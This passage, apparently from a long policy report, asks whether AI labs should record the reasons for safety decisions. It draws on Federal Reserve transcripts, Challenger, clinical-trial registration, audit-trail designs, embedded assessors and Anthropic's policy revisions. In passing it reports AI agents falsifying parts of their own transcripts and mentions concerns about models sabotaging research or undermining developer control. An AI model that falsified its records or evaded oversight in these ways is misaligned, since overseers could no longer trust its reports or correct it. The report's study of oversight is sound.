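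The economy also recovered around 1993, and the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions. To separate the effect of publicity from these changes, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more.

Newer members came better prepared to discuss the economy than their experienced colleagues, using more figures and covering more topics. In the policy debate, they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent.

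Hansen and colleagues weighed the benefit of better preparation against the harm from conformity by measuring how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others later discussed. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit was at least as large as the harm.

That conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The study doesn't measure whether decisions got better, and a member can influence what colleagues discuss without improving the interest rate they choose. Some of the disagreement may also have moved to private conversations before the meetings. Greenspan used to visit the governors, who worked in the same buildings, to explain which way he was leaning. But the results were stronger for the presidents of the regional banks, who had fewer chances to talk privately, so private conversations probably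 don't explain all of the results.

An AI lab's decision record could have a smaller effect than these transcripts did, because it wouldn't normally quote every remark and the public might never see it. The effect could also be larger, because the committee's members mostly risked embarrassment, while a lab's staff may also worry about lawsuits from people their model has harmed. The two halves of the meeting suggest that a lab could sensibly ask for written assessments beforehand, where the prospect of a reader seems to help, and leave the debate itself unrecorded. Anyone who still objected could write a short note afterwards.

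### Freedom of information and empty files

Politicians and officials often say that freedom-of-information laws, which let the public ask for government documents, lead civil servants to write less down. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover examined this claim in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), drawing on interviews with officials. They found a few examples but little sign of a general decline in record-keeping. Officials often thought that having no record was more dangerous than having one published, and the researchers thought that email and more informal ways of governing had changed record-keeping more than the law had. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the law in 2012 couldn't decide with any certainty whether it had discouraged candour.

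There are certainly individual cases of officials being wary of leaving a record. In August 2020 Ken Thomson, a senior Scottish official, reminded colleagues in a pandemic WhatsApp group that their messages were "discoverable under FOI" and told them to know where the "clear chat" button was. The UK's Covid inquiry made this public in January 2024.

One message can't show how common the habit is. Interviews may understate it, because officials would have to admit to something improper, and no one can count the notes that officials never wrote. The Federal Reserve studies are more convincing because a secret record from the earlier period was available for comparison. An AI lab could make a similar comparison by letting an outside researcher survey its staff anonymously, before and after it introduced decision records, about doubts they kept to themselves.

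### Demands for AI labs' records

Regulators and courts have begun to ask for AI companies' internal documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others (Brinsa, *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, 2026). By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

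The FTC also planned to ask METR, an outside evaluator, for information. A regulator could therefore still obtain a sensitive record that a lab has given to an evaluator, and evaluators too may become more careful about what they write.

*Musk v. OpenAI* shows how personal such documents can be. In 2017 Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept private notes while the founders argued with Elon Musk about the organisation's future. In one, he worried that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and changed its form three months later, "it was a lie". Musk's lawyers obtained the notes, and the judge cited them in January 2026 when she allowed the case to go to trial. OpenAI replied that Musk's side had quoted them out of context. The notes were valuable evidence because Brockman had written them for himself, and other executives may decide to stop keeping private notes.

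There is little evidence so far that anyone at an AI lab has been less candid because their reasons would be recorded. The nearest example is in a letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026). It quotes a press report that some OpenAI employees avoided a Slack channel about a possible investment in Helion, a fusion company that Altman had backed, because they were "worried that what they said about the transaction might wind up in court". This fits the objection, but it is a second-hand account of a conflict of interest, which people have unusually good reasons not to discuss in writing. It also predates the FTC's subpoenas, and it is not known whether those have changed how anyone records safety decisions.

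### Ways to protect candour, and what they cost

The simplest protection is to limit who reads the record. American freedom-of-information law offers a model. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that agencies could usually withhold the advice officials gave before a decision, but had to release documents explaining a final decision. A lab could likewise publish its reasons and show the arguments leading up to them only to its board and an embedded assessor. One proposal would also leave the objectors' names with a supervisor. The public would then learn why the lab went ahead, but not how many of its own experts objected. Marking the record confidential within the company also wouldn't protect it from a subpoena.

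Labs could also delay publication, but the Federal Reserve's experience is discouraging, because members changed how they spoke even though the public would not see the transcripts for five years. A five-year delay would also mean that the public could not read a lab's 2026 explanation for releasing a model until 2031, probably long after the company had replaced the model and perhaps the managers. A delay of six months or a year would keep the record more useful to the public but presumably protect candour less.

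Lawmakers could give decision records legal protection, as they do for cockpit voice recordings. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing these recordings but lets it publish relevant parts of the transcript. In a lawsuit, a judge may let the parties hear a recording only after reviewing it in private and finding that the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial.

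The comparison has two weaknesses. A cockpit recorder runs automatically, so the law doesn't have to persuade pilots to write anything down. More importantly, the public gives up the recording but gets a thorough investigation by a government body that has heard all of it. No such body investigates AI incidents in the United States. If Congress protected labs' records without creating one, people harmed by a model would lose some of their best evidence. Companies would also be tempted to call ordinary documents "decision records", much as Google's staff copied in lawyers.

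A narrower law could bar the use of recorded objections to prove fault in claims for damages, but still let regulators and criminal investigators use them. This would directly address the fear of juries. Injured people would still be at a disadvantage, because they would have to use other evidence to prove what the company knew.

Punishing companies that destroy records doesn't reduce public scrutiny, but it addresses only part of the problem. Under federal court rules, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic messages were unfavourable to the company only if it had a duty to keep them and meant to deprive the other side of them. This doesn't cover notes that were never taken, as at GM. A penalty would have to come with a duty to write records, like the FDA's rule on differences of opinion. Even that duty wouldn't guarantee candour, because a frightened employee can satisfy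 it by writing "concerns discussed and resolved".

The last reply is that a record benefits people who decide honestly. The FTC expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a lab that tells customers its agents are "isolated" is safer if it has a dated file showing who checked this. The NRC staff's technical assessment similarly helped defend them over Davis-Besse.

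GM's engineers, too, might have benefited from recording their reasons. Suppose they had written in 2005, "We are not fixing the switch, because a driver can still steer a stalled car and the airbags will work." The note would have looked terrible in court, and jurors like Viscusi's mock jurors might well have punished GM for it. But it would also have been good evidence of an honest mistake, and any colleague who knew how the airbags worked could have corrected the mistake that week.

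## The objection that logs and outside access matter more than reasons

If GM had changed the part number when it changed the ignition switch, its investigators could have seen that the part was different and solved the puzzle without knowing anyone's reasons. If an AI lab keeps complete logs and test results, perhaps investigators can likewise reconstruct its decisions from those and ask the staff about anything missing, so nobody would have to write down reasons.

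Even people who think reasons are useful may doubt that recording them achieves much. A record changes nothing unless someone independent of the company can read it and act on it.

### How an audit trail works

Ojewale and colleagues published a detailed design for such logs in January 2026. Their audit trail is a dated sequence of technical events and management decisions that covers a model's whole life:

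- Training: the data sources, how staff filtered them, the approval to start a large training run, and any exceptions for particular data.
- Adapting the model for a particular use: the data and settings, the test results, what the tests covered and their known limits.
- Release: who authorised it, for what use and on what conditions.
- Operation: the exact version and settings in use, who can change them, and every later change.
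- Problems: when somebody noticed the problem, who handled it, what evidence they consulted and what they decided.

Software records most of the technical events automatically. People enter decisions through a short form. A decision can be an approval, a waiver that allows an exception to a normal control, or an attestation, such as a statement that the tests are complete.

Entries include codes for the model version and where it is running. An auditor can compare the version in an approval with the version in the release entry, and easily see if, for example, a manager approved version 3.1 but the engineers released 3.2. A company can also require a matching approval before any release.

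The system exposes tampering by giving each entry a check code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. Suppose a manager approves a release the day after it went live, and later changes the date to make the approval look earlier. The altered entry no longer produces the code that the next entry depends on, so a simple check reveals the change. But someone who controls the whole file could recalculate all the later codes, or delete the newest entries. So an outsider needs to hold a copy of a recent code, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest using outside time-stamping services for this.

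The check can't detect an entry that was false from the start. This matters for AI agents, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the system monitoring an agent write the log, never the agent itself.

The decision form includes a space for the reason, so the design is not really an alternative to recording reasons. But the form has no separate space for rejected options or objections, and a busy manager could write just "meets requirements" as the reason.

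Ojewale and colleagues accept that an audit trail doesn't provide a "causal explanation". In their example of a bank whose chatbot gave bad mortgage advice, the bank can look up versions and approvals instead of relying on memory, but it still has to interview staff to understand what went wrong. The researchers built a small working version of the software but did not test whether it helps auditors find more faults. They suggest field experiments on whether such records change how people behave.

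### What a log leaves out

Logs are most useful for establishing events, such as what ran, when, and who approved it. But much of a decision consists of rejecting other options. If a manager considers a restricted release and rejects it, there may be no event for a system to record.

The table below applies this to staff who let a test continue after a warning, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June.

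| Question | Log | Interview months later |
|---|---|---|
| What access did the agents have? | Yes | Unreliable |
| When did the warning arrive, and who dealt with it? | Yes | Probably |
| Had that person seen an alert about administrator rights? | Yes, if the system records who opens what | Perhaps |
| Did they consider stopping only some of the agents? | No | Perhaps |
| Why did they think the test could go on? | No | Yes, but hindsight may have changed the answer |

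The third question was the main uncertainty about the advice of 27 June, so a good log could have made a written reason much less necessary. If nobody opened the alert, the staff probably didn't know about the administrator rights, although a colleague could have told them in person. If they did open it, investigators would still need to find out why it didn't worry them.

A log can record nearly the whole reason for a decision that software makes. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a safety system for small language models that keeps a "Decision Trace" of the rule applied, the evidence consulted and the result. Its first stage lets a request through if it matches a list of harmless patterns. Otherwise, it rejects the request if a rule or a detection program flags it. An entry that names the rule fully explains the rejection, because nothing else played a part, but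 it doesn't explain why somebody put a pattern on the harmless list.

The system also records requests that it allows, because letting something continue is a decision too. AI labs could apply the same principle to decisions by their staff. If staff had been required to record only the tests they stopped, there would have been no entry about 27 June.

### What interviews recover

Investigators can get some of the missing reasons by asking. The NRC's inspector general reconstructed two votes on Davis-Besse that nobody had written down. An interviewer can also ask follow-up questions, while a reader has only what the author thought to include.

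Outside evaluators of AI labs already combine interviews with documents, so they can read a company's reasoning and also question the people behind it. When METR reviewed an early Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used existing internal papers, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For its updated review of the February 2026 report, METR could also draw on a draft of an internal Anthropic review and on answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review.

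Memory limits what interviews can recover. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes. After the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People tended to remember their estimates as higher than they had been for events they thought had happened, and lower for events they thought had not. The researchers could measure the error only because they had the original estimates in writing.

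An engineer who let OpenAI's test continue might therefore sincerely remember being more worried than they were. A manager whose career depends on the answer has further reasons to misremember. At GM, Valukas often could not establish who had made a decision, even after many interviews.

Staff also leave, as METR's technical contact at OpenAI did. Former employees may speak more freely than current ones, but the company can't instruct them to attend an interview, and confidentiality agreements may restrict what they can say.

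Asking sooner would avoid many of these problems. An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access to a company, could question the person who made the decision that same week and keep dated notes. These notes may be more trustworthy than the company's own document because the assessor does not have to defend the release.

Assessors wouldn't have time to hold an interview about every decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews at Anthropic in 11 weeks, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. At that pace, one interview for each of 300 decisions would take more than four years. METR had a lot of other work, so a team that only did interviews would be much faster. It would still make sense for the lab to write short records of most decisions and for assessors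 to ask about the few that matter most.

### A record with a reader who can act

*Who Can Say No?*, the October 2026 paper by Rosenbacke and colleagues, addresses the complaint that records change nothing. Its decision record has five parts:

- the people behind the evidence
- any earlier objections, with the objectors' names
- the name of the decider
- whether it was still possible to halt or reverse the decision
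- the results.

The challenge has to come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through. The record then shows whether the named decision-maker accepted the challenge, overrode it or ignored it.

An independent supervisor inside the company reads everything. The public gets a summary of who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The supervisor keeps the evidence and the objectors' names confidential, so that junior staff can object without being punished. The company must give a reason and a time limit for anything it leaves out of the summary.

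None of the five parts of this record is for the decider's own reasons or the options they rejected. The record clearly requires reasons only in the written reply to a warning. If nobody had objected to the release of the invented model A, the record could have named the head of safety without explaining where the 20% limit came from.

Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow the distinction between answerability and accountability from research on public accountability. The head of safety is answerable if they have to explain the five-point allowance for weak testing. They are accountable only if a poor explanation can lead to consequences such as a new test, a change to the rules, compensation for people harmed or a penalty.

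The supervisor is meant to provide those consequences. A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board and finally to an independent body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could also halt a few kinds of action, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a sandbox. The supervisor would be paid from a fund that all the participating labs contribute to, so that no lab pays its own supervisor.

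The accident investigations support the claim that accountability requires both a record of the reasons and someone who reads it. At Davis-Besse, GAO had the legal power to read the NRC's files but couldn't judge the decision, partly because the files didn't include the reasons for it. The Nimrod had a long safety case, but someone at the independent adviser approved reports without reading them.

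Power to act doesn't guarantee action either. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of Switzerland's financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest ones, before the bank collapsed in 2023. But publishing a critical report can sometimes be enough to prompt change. GAO couldn't order the NRC to do anything, yet the NRC later adopted a procedure for documenting urgent decisions.

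*Who Can Say No?* is a proposal that no AI lab has tried. It lists 50 older institutions with a similar purpose, from football referees to quarantine, but says that theory doesn't establish that its measures would work. Three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The paper also recognises that naming people could backfire, because someone who fears blame may choose whichever decision is easiest to defend.

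For now, the paper asks labs only to record decisions, say publicly who holds which powers, and report a few numbers, including how many decisions changed after a challenge. The supervisor would get the power to stop things later, first by contract and then by law. By the paper's definition, a lab that did only what the paper asks for now would be answerable but not fully accountable.

### What embedded assessors may see and publish

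The embedded assessor is the nearest thing to such a supervisor. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it was giving a METR team "employee-like access" because it wanted to be publicly accountable for its decisions but couldn't publish everything relevant to them. Some of the information, it said, could help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators would read the private material and publish their evidence and conclusions.

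Six METR employees use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four outside groups. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, access depends on what each assessment needs. It can include models in training, source code, test data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible.

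One of the groups is Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, data, test results, monitoring records and researchers |
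| Redactions | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the assessor can disclose about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions |

One of Apollo's terms makes written reasons more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a warning because of a release date. Without a document, OpenAI could keep that out of the report by declining to confirm it. A dated record of that reason would presumably count as independent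 proof, although OpenAI could still ask Apollo to redact it.

Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

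A bigger limitation for anyone interested in decisions is that all four groups could finish their assessments without learning why an executive approved a training run. Apollo will examine four claims about models, including that training did not encourage them to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

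The objection seems mistaken even if the only aim is to understand the models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms, including how it responds to worrying behaviour, as on the model. Decision records would be among the best evidence of how a company really responds.

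Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to have the power to stop a release, which none of these assessors has. METR meets part of their test because it took no payment from Anthropic for its 11-week assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

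### What assessors have done with written reasons

METR's published work shows how an outsider can use a company's written reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR responded in its original review: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR could not have made that criticism from logs and test scores alone, because it was assessing the reasoning that led from the evidence to the conclusion.

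The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative for the public.

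This finding depended on both a written argument and someone with access to the private version. An interview might have revealed that Anthropic's staff were unsure, but it wouldn't have shown as precisely what the public version left out.

Anthropic gave METR access to evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

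All of this work concerned arguments about risk or the speed of research. So far, no embedded assessor seems to have published a finding on why a company approved a particular release, or complained that the reasons were missing. The pilots at OpenAI began too recently to have produced much. METR might have noted missing reasons in its earlier investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but the agreed scope excluded how OpenAI's staff had handled the warnings.

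Outside access may also achieve little until companies write more down. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because they don't normally make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Apollo wants to organise its work around such claims. If a company wrote in a decision record, "we released model A because its true ability is below 25%, and we will reconsider if a test shows otherwise", an assessor would have something definite to check.

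## Whether recorded reasons help to catch drift from safety commitments

A claim as specific as "its true ability is below 25%" also helps someone check years later whether the lab still keeps to its own standard. Anyone checking for drift has to notice when the lab changes the text of a commitment and judge whether it had a good reason. They also have to notice when the lab stops doing what the text describes without changing the text, which is often the hardest of the three tasks.

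Software needs only the old and new versions of a text to mark every changed word. Recorded reasons help little with noticing changes, so their value for detecting drift depends on how much they help with the other two tasks.

### Challenger: years of written reasons

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed the joint, the second as a backup for the first. The presidential commission led by William Rogers (1986) found that NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for more than four years that gas was damaging the rings. The design did not allow for any such damage, but NASA and Thiokol kept accepting it, usually in writing.

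| When | Finding | What NASA or Thiokol wrote | Who missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas eroded 0.053 inches of a first ring | No entry in the problem-tracking system at NASA's Marshall centre | The top-level review before the next flight |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not seal once the joint flexed | The joint had no dependable backup; headquarters waived the rule requiring one in March 1983 | Marshall's tracking system, which still listed a backup in March 1986 |
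| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in a laboratory | Nobody senior |
| January 1985 | Soot got past the first ring in two joints, on the coldest launch so far | "acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" | The top-level review, which got little more than this line |
| April 1985 | 0.171 inches of a first ring eroded, and the second ring was damaged too | A formal bar on further launches, then six waivers in a row | The two senior officials responsible for the launch decision |

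The 1984 reasoning was specific enough for later evidence to contradict it, and in April 1985 the erosion was nearly double the stated maximum. NASA noticed, and so Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed the bar on launches. But he could also waive it, and he did so for each of the next six flights. The engineers had decided that the first ring had never sealed properly and that a stronger leak test would catch the same fault in future.

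Anyone who read the whole file could have found a contradiction in it. The December 1982 form described the joint as having no dependable backup, while the line from early 1985 relied on "redundancy". There was an argument for relying on it, because the second ring could still seal in the first fraction of a second, before the joint flexed. But nobody was required to reconcile the two documents.

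On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the rings colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, their temperature at the January 1985 launch. Thiokol's managers overruled them and faxed NASA a page of reasons for launching. One reason was that the second ring would seal if the first did not. The two senior officials never heard about the engineers' objection. The commission thought the launch might well not have gone ahead if they had.

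The sociologist Diane Vaughan is less hopeful in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's rules. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, wrote down why it was acceptable and presented the argument for review. They then judged the next case against the damage they had just accepted. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

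One episode fits Vaughan's explanation better than the commission's. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol briefed NASA headquarters on the history of the erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying while engineers improved the joint. The commission later judged that the briefing was detailed enough that the joint should have been repaired before the next flight. So at least some senior people saw the evidence and a written reason to keep flying, and they accepted the reason.

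Challenger is therefore strong evidence that written reasons do not stop drift. They may even have contributed to it, since a reviewer who had accepted one argument had a precedent for accepting the next. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote that the criteria in these reviews "often develop a gradually decreasing strictness". NASA later accepted foam damage in much the same way before it lost Columbia.

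But the file did contain what a checker would have needed, including a numerical limit and the date on which NASA had stopped counting on the backup. NASA lacked an independent person whose job was to compare each new reason with the original one. If an AI lab raises a limit from 20% to 22%, 24% and then 26%, a reviewer who compares each limit only with the previous one may see nothing alarming. Checking the first record will show that 26% is above the 25% that the lab's own specialists once called dangerous.

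### Commitments that medical researchers register

Medical researchers have measured what happens when people must state their plans publicly in advance. A clinical trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If a useless drug is tested on 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can therefore make a failure look like a success. To prevent this, they now register the main outcome before the trial.

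Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the same US institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). The US public trial registry opened in 2000, and registration then became standard for such trials.

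The drop is striking, though comparing two periods can't prove that registration caused it. Drug company sponsorship did not explain the difference, but ordinary treatment for heart disease had also improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an extra benefit.

Registration also did not stop researchers from changing which outcomes they reported. In the COMPare project (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks with its registered plan. On average, the 67 trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones, and each included about five new outcomes that were not declared as new. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters, with a median delay of 99 days. Individual journals published anywhere from none to all of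 the letters they received.

All five journals had endorsed a reporting standard that lets researchers change an outcome as long as they declare the change and give the reason, so the COMPare team did not object to declared changes. The team found undeclared changes using only the plan and the published paper. The registry made this kind of drift easy to prove, but most of the team's letters went unpublished because the editors, who could have acted, often saw no problem.

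Readers can check Anthropic's list of safety goals in a similar way. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal method for getting around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding such weaknesses. In October Anthropic announced that it had met the goal early, and it keeps the original wording in an archive beside the result. Readers can compare the two and ask why the goal covered both kinds of weapon while the announced comparison used bounties on the biological safeguards. There may be a simple explanation, such as a lack of bounties on the chemical safeguards.

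### Checking whether assumptions still hold

A registered plan helps when someone publishes a result to compare with it, but much of a lab's safety work produces no such result. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argues that organisations should monitor ordinary operations for early signs of an accident by checking the assumptions behind their safety measures. Those assumptions may be wrong from the start or become wrong as people and equipment change.

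The method has four steps:

- Analyse how the system could cause harm, and write down every assumption on which its safety depends.
- Build in protections that keep each assumption true, and prepare for the possibility that it fails.
- Decide how to check each assumption, how often, who will do it and what they must do if it has failed.
- Name in advance the events that require a fresh look, such as a new kind of user.

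Leveson warns against checking only the assumptions that seem likely to fail, because people are bad at estimating that likelihood. She would prioritize the assumptions whose failure could do the most damage.

The method could have caught a lapse at an AI lab that nobody could have found by reading the lab's policy. Anthropic had promised to maintain its weapons-screening software, but for 11 months the software did not run on its contractors' conversations, while the text of the commitment stayed the same. The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

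A recorded reason would not have revealed the gap either. If Anthropic had written "the risk is very low because our filters screen every conversation", the sentence would have continued to look true. But someone reading it would have known what to check. About 400,000 exchanges a day went unscreened, 133 million in total, so checking even a handful of contractors' conversations each day would have exposed the problem almost at once.

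Leveson's paper proposes this method without measuring whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents. The method also takes discipline, because the checks can lapse. An AI lab has an advantage over a chemical plant or an airline because software could run many of its checks automatically.

Anthropic's current rule partly addresses drift. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. This works only if somebody notices the departure, and outside reviewers often can't. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its arguments made sense, but not whether staff were doing what it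 described. Checking that requires logs or the kind of access that embedded assessors have.

### Anthropic's policy from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of changes since the first version in 2023 and gives at least a brief reason for most of them. According to its policy page, Anthropic also publishes marked-up copies of several versions. There are none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, the two biggest rewrites, so readers have to make the most important comparisons themselves.

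When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024, it admitted that it had fallen short of the first version in four ways. It had finished a round of tests three days late, left basic techniques out of some tests, and replaced the specified tests of autonomous ability without updating the policy. In one area, it had also not designed its tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous. The policy called for a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in computing power and efficiency. Anthropic said that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence, and judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk.

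The company then changed the rules in three of the four areas. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, clarified the wording about replacing tests and dropped the sixfold margin. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, complaining that the new policy had replaced precise commitments with vaguer ones.

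The text alone can't show whether this change was learning or drift, because a company that fixes a bad rule and one that excuses itself from a good rule both end up with a rule that matches what they were already doing. The recorded reasons help a little, because they gave outsiders a prediction to follow up. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to run frequent tests when they could have been running thorough ones, so the longer interval should have led to better tests. METR found that, by February 2026, most of the tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative. That isn't a fair trial of the longer interval, since the models had improved so quickly.

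The company also defended the three-day delay, saying it had let staff improve their techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company admitted on the same page that some tests lacked basic techniques of this kind. Only someone with access to the test records could tell whether both statements were about the same tests.

### An exclusion made eight days early

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its main security standard, ASL-3. The standard had already excluded thefts by "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government, and the change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it was applying ASL-3 for the first time.

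Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research accused Anthropic of quietly weakening the requirement at the last minute so that it could comply. On its website, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" to a footnote.

The reason in the log is more useful to an outsider than that description. According to the log, the standard was meant to stop large numbers of people from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a trick that got around the model's safeguards than through theft, and relatively few employees could steal a model anyway. For the danger that a model speeds up AI research, the company's main worry was sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't depend on theft.

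Critics can test each part. For example, one thief could publish a stolen model online, giving large numbers of people access to it without safeguards. The claim about the number of employees can also go out of date. In July 2026 Anthropic cited its "ongoing growth" as a reason for tighter secrecy inside the company. Growth doesn't necessarily mean that more people can steal a model, but under Leveson's method it would be a signal to count those people again.

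The log doesn't include an explanation of why the company changed the standard eight days before it had to meet it. The argument about weapons would have been just as good, or as bad, a year earlier. The company may have examined the footnote only once it was about to matter, or it may have found that it couldn't comply. Readers could tell which from a record of when staff first raised the change and what they knew then about the company's defences.

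### The end of the pause commitment

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, identifies two justifications for the change. One is that a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful competitors. The other is that the old rules discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could have forced the company to stop.

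The commitment had contained an escape clause from the start, which Williams and Freund traced through the earlier versions. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing towards a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it applied whenever a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, a much more ordinary situation. The broader clause was an important step on the way to version 3.0. In its log, Anthropic explains the eleven October 2024 changes it calls the most notable, but this isn't among them. Readers could find the change by comparing the footnotes, but not by relying on the recorded reasons.

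The critics disagreed about how bad the February change was. The blogger thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also disliked it at first, but came to think that admitting the constraints was better than retaining a promise that Anthropic wouldn't follow in practice. They still worried that Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

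The two justifications gave outsiders a lot to test. If the old rules discouraged the company from reporting bad news, it should have reported more of it once those rules were gone. In August, according to ai.rud.is, the company raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological weapons for the worse. These changes fit the argument, but the models had also become more capable, so the company might have raised its assessments under the old rules too.

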